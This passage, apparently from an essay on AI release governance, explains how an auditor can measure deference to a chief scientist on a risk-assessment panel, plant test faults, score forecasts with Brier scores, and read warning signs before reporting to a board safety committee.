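(4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.75

The assessor has moved 0.75 of the way, nearly twice the average of 0.39 in the experiments that Bailey and colleagues combined. One such result means little. But if the average shift across five releases is 0.75 towards the chief scientist and 0.2 towards everyone else, the chief executive should probably treat the final answers as little more than the chief scientist's opinion.

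When two people's estimates start close together, a tiny change can produce a misleadingly large weight. Someone who moves from 3% to 1% after hearing 2%, for example, gets a weight of 2. The auditor should therefore set a minimum gap and leave out cases below it. The weight also depends on the scale. If she uses the logarithms of the odds instead of percentages, the assessor who moved from 10% to 4% gets a weight of 0.58. She should choose the scale before she sees the answers, for the same reason that the chief executive should choose his rule beforehand.

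A high weight could also mean that the chief scientist gave good reasons. The auditor can test this when the chief scientist and a junior colleague happen to give the same estimate for similar reasons. In a practice exercise, the coordinator could show the chief scientist's page to a randomly chosen half of the assessors and the junior colleague's page to the rest. If assessors who see the chief scientist's page move their estimates much further towards hers than the others move towards the junior colleague's, they are responding to her name.

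To test whether the panel reads the evidence carefully, the auditor could plant a known fault in a practice file. For example, she could change a summary to report 200 test runs when the logs contain only 120. She should never leave a false result in the file for a real decision. Assessors should agree in advance to occasional exercises, as the fingerprint experts did, without knowing when one is happening.

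The auditor should check whether the fault is reported at every stage up to the chief executive. If the engineer notices the missing runs but the final summary leaves them out, the company needs to fix the summary rather than the engineer's review. A single miss isn't alarming, because a panel that catches 80% of such faults will still miss one in five. Three misses in a row are more worrying, because the same panel would do that less than 1% of the time.

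Finally, she could score the forecasts. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If someone broke the filter, an assessor who had given that a 20% chance would score 0.64, and one who had given it 60% would score 0.16. If nobody broke it, they would score 0.04 and 0.36.

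One release can't show who forecasts better, especially when the events are rare. Suppose one assessor always puts the chance of a serious incident at 3% and another at 30%. A release without an incident is only about 1.4 times as likely if the first is right as it is if the second is right. Ten releases without an incident would be about 26 times as likely, but few companies will make ten comparable releases before their models and safeguards change completely. The auditor will learn faster from questions with quick answers, such as the earlier one about the two hired hackers.

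Most of the warning signs have an innocent explanation, so the auditor should look further before accusing anyone.

| Warning sign | Innocent reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The final answers are much closer together than the first | The discussion cleared up a misunderstanding or brought out a new fact | Whether people can name the fact that changed their minds |
| Everyone moves towards the chief scientist | She had better evidence | Whether they move as far when a junior presents the same evidence |
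| Nobody files a formal dissent for a year | People settled their doubts earlier, or no release was risky | What became of the doubts in the separate judgments |
| The chief executive overrides the combined answer | He learned something after the panel had finished | Whether he wrote down what it was at the time |
| Nobody finds the planted fault | It was too obscure, or the assessors had too little time | Whether they find easier faults, or the same kind with another day |
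| One assessor's warnings never come true | The company listened and fixed the problem | Which safeguards changed after each warning |

The last row matters most for people who often disagree. Suppose the hacker gives a 60% chance that someone will break the filter, and the company spends a month strengthening it because of him. The filter may then hold, in which case his forecast will score badly. A company that ranked its assessors by score alone would drop the person who had helped it most. The auditor should score him on the filter he examined, for instance by having the hired hackers attack the old version as well as the new one.

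The auditor should report to the board's safety committee, because the chief executive is one of the people whose influence she is measuring.
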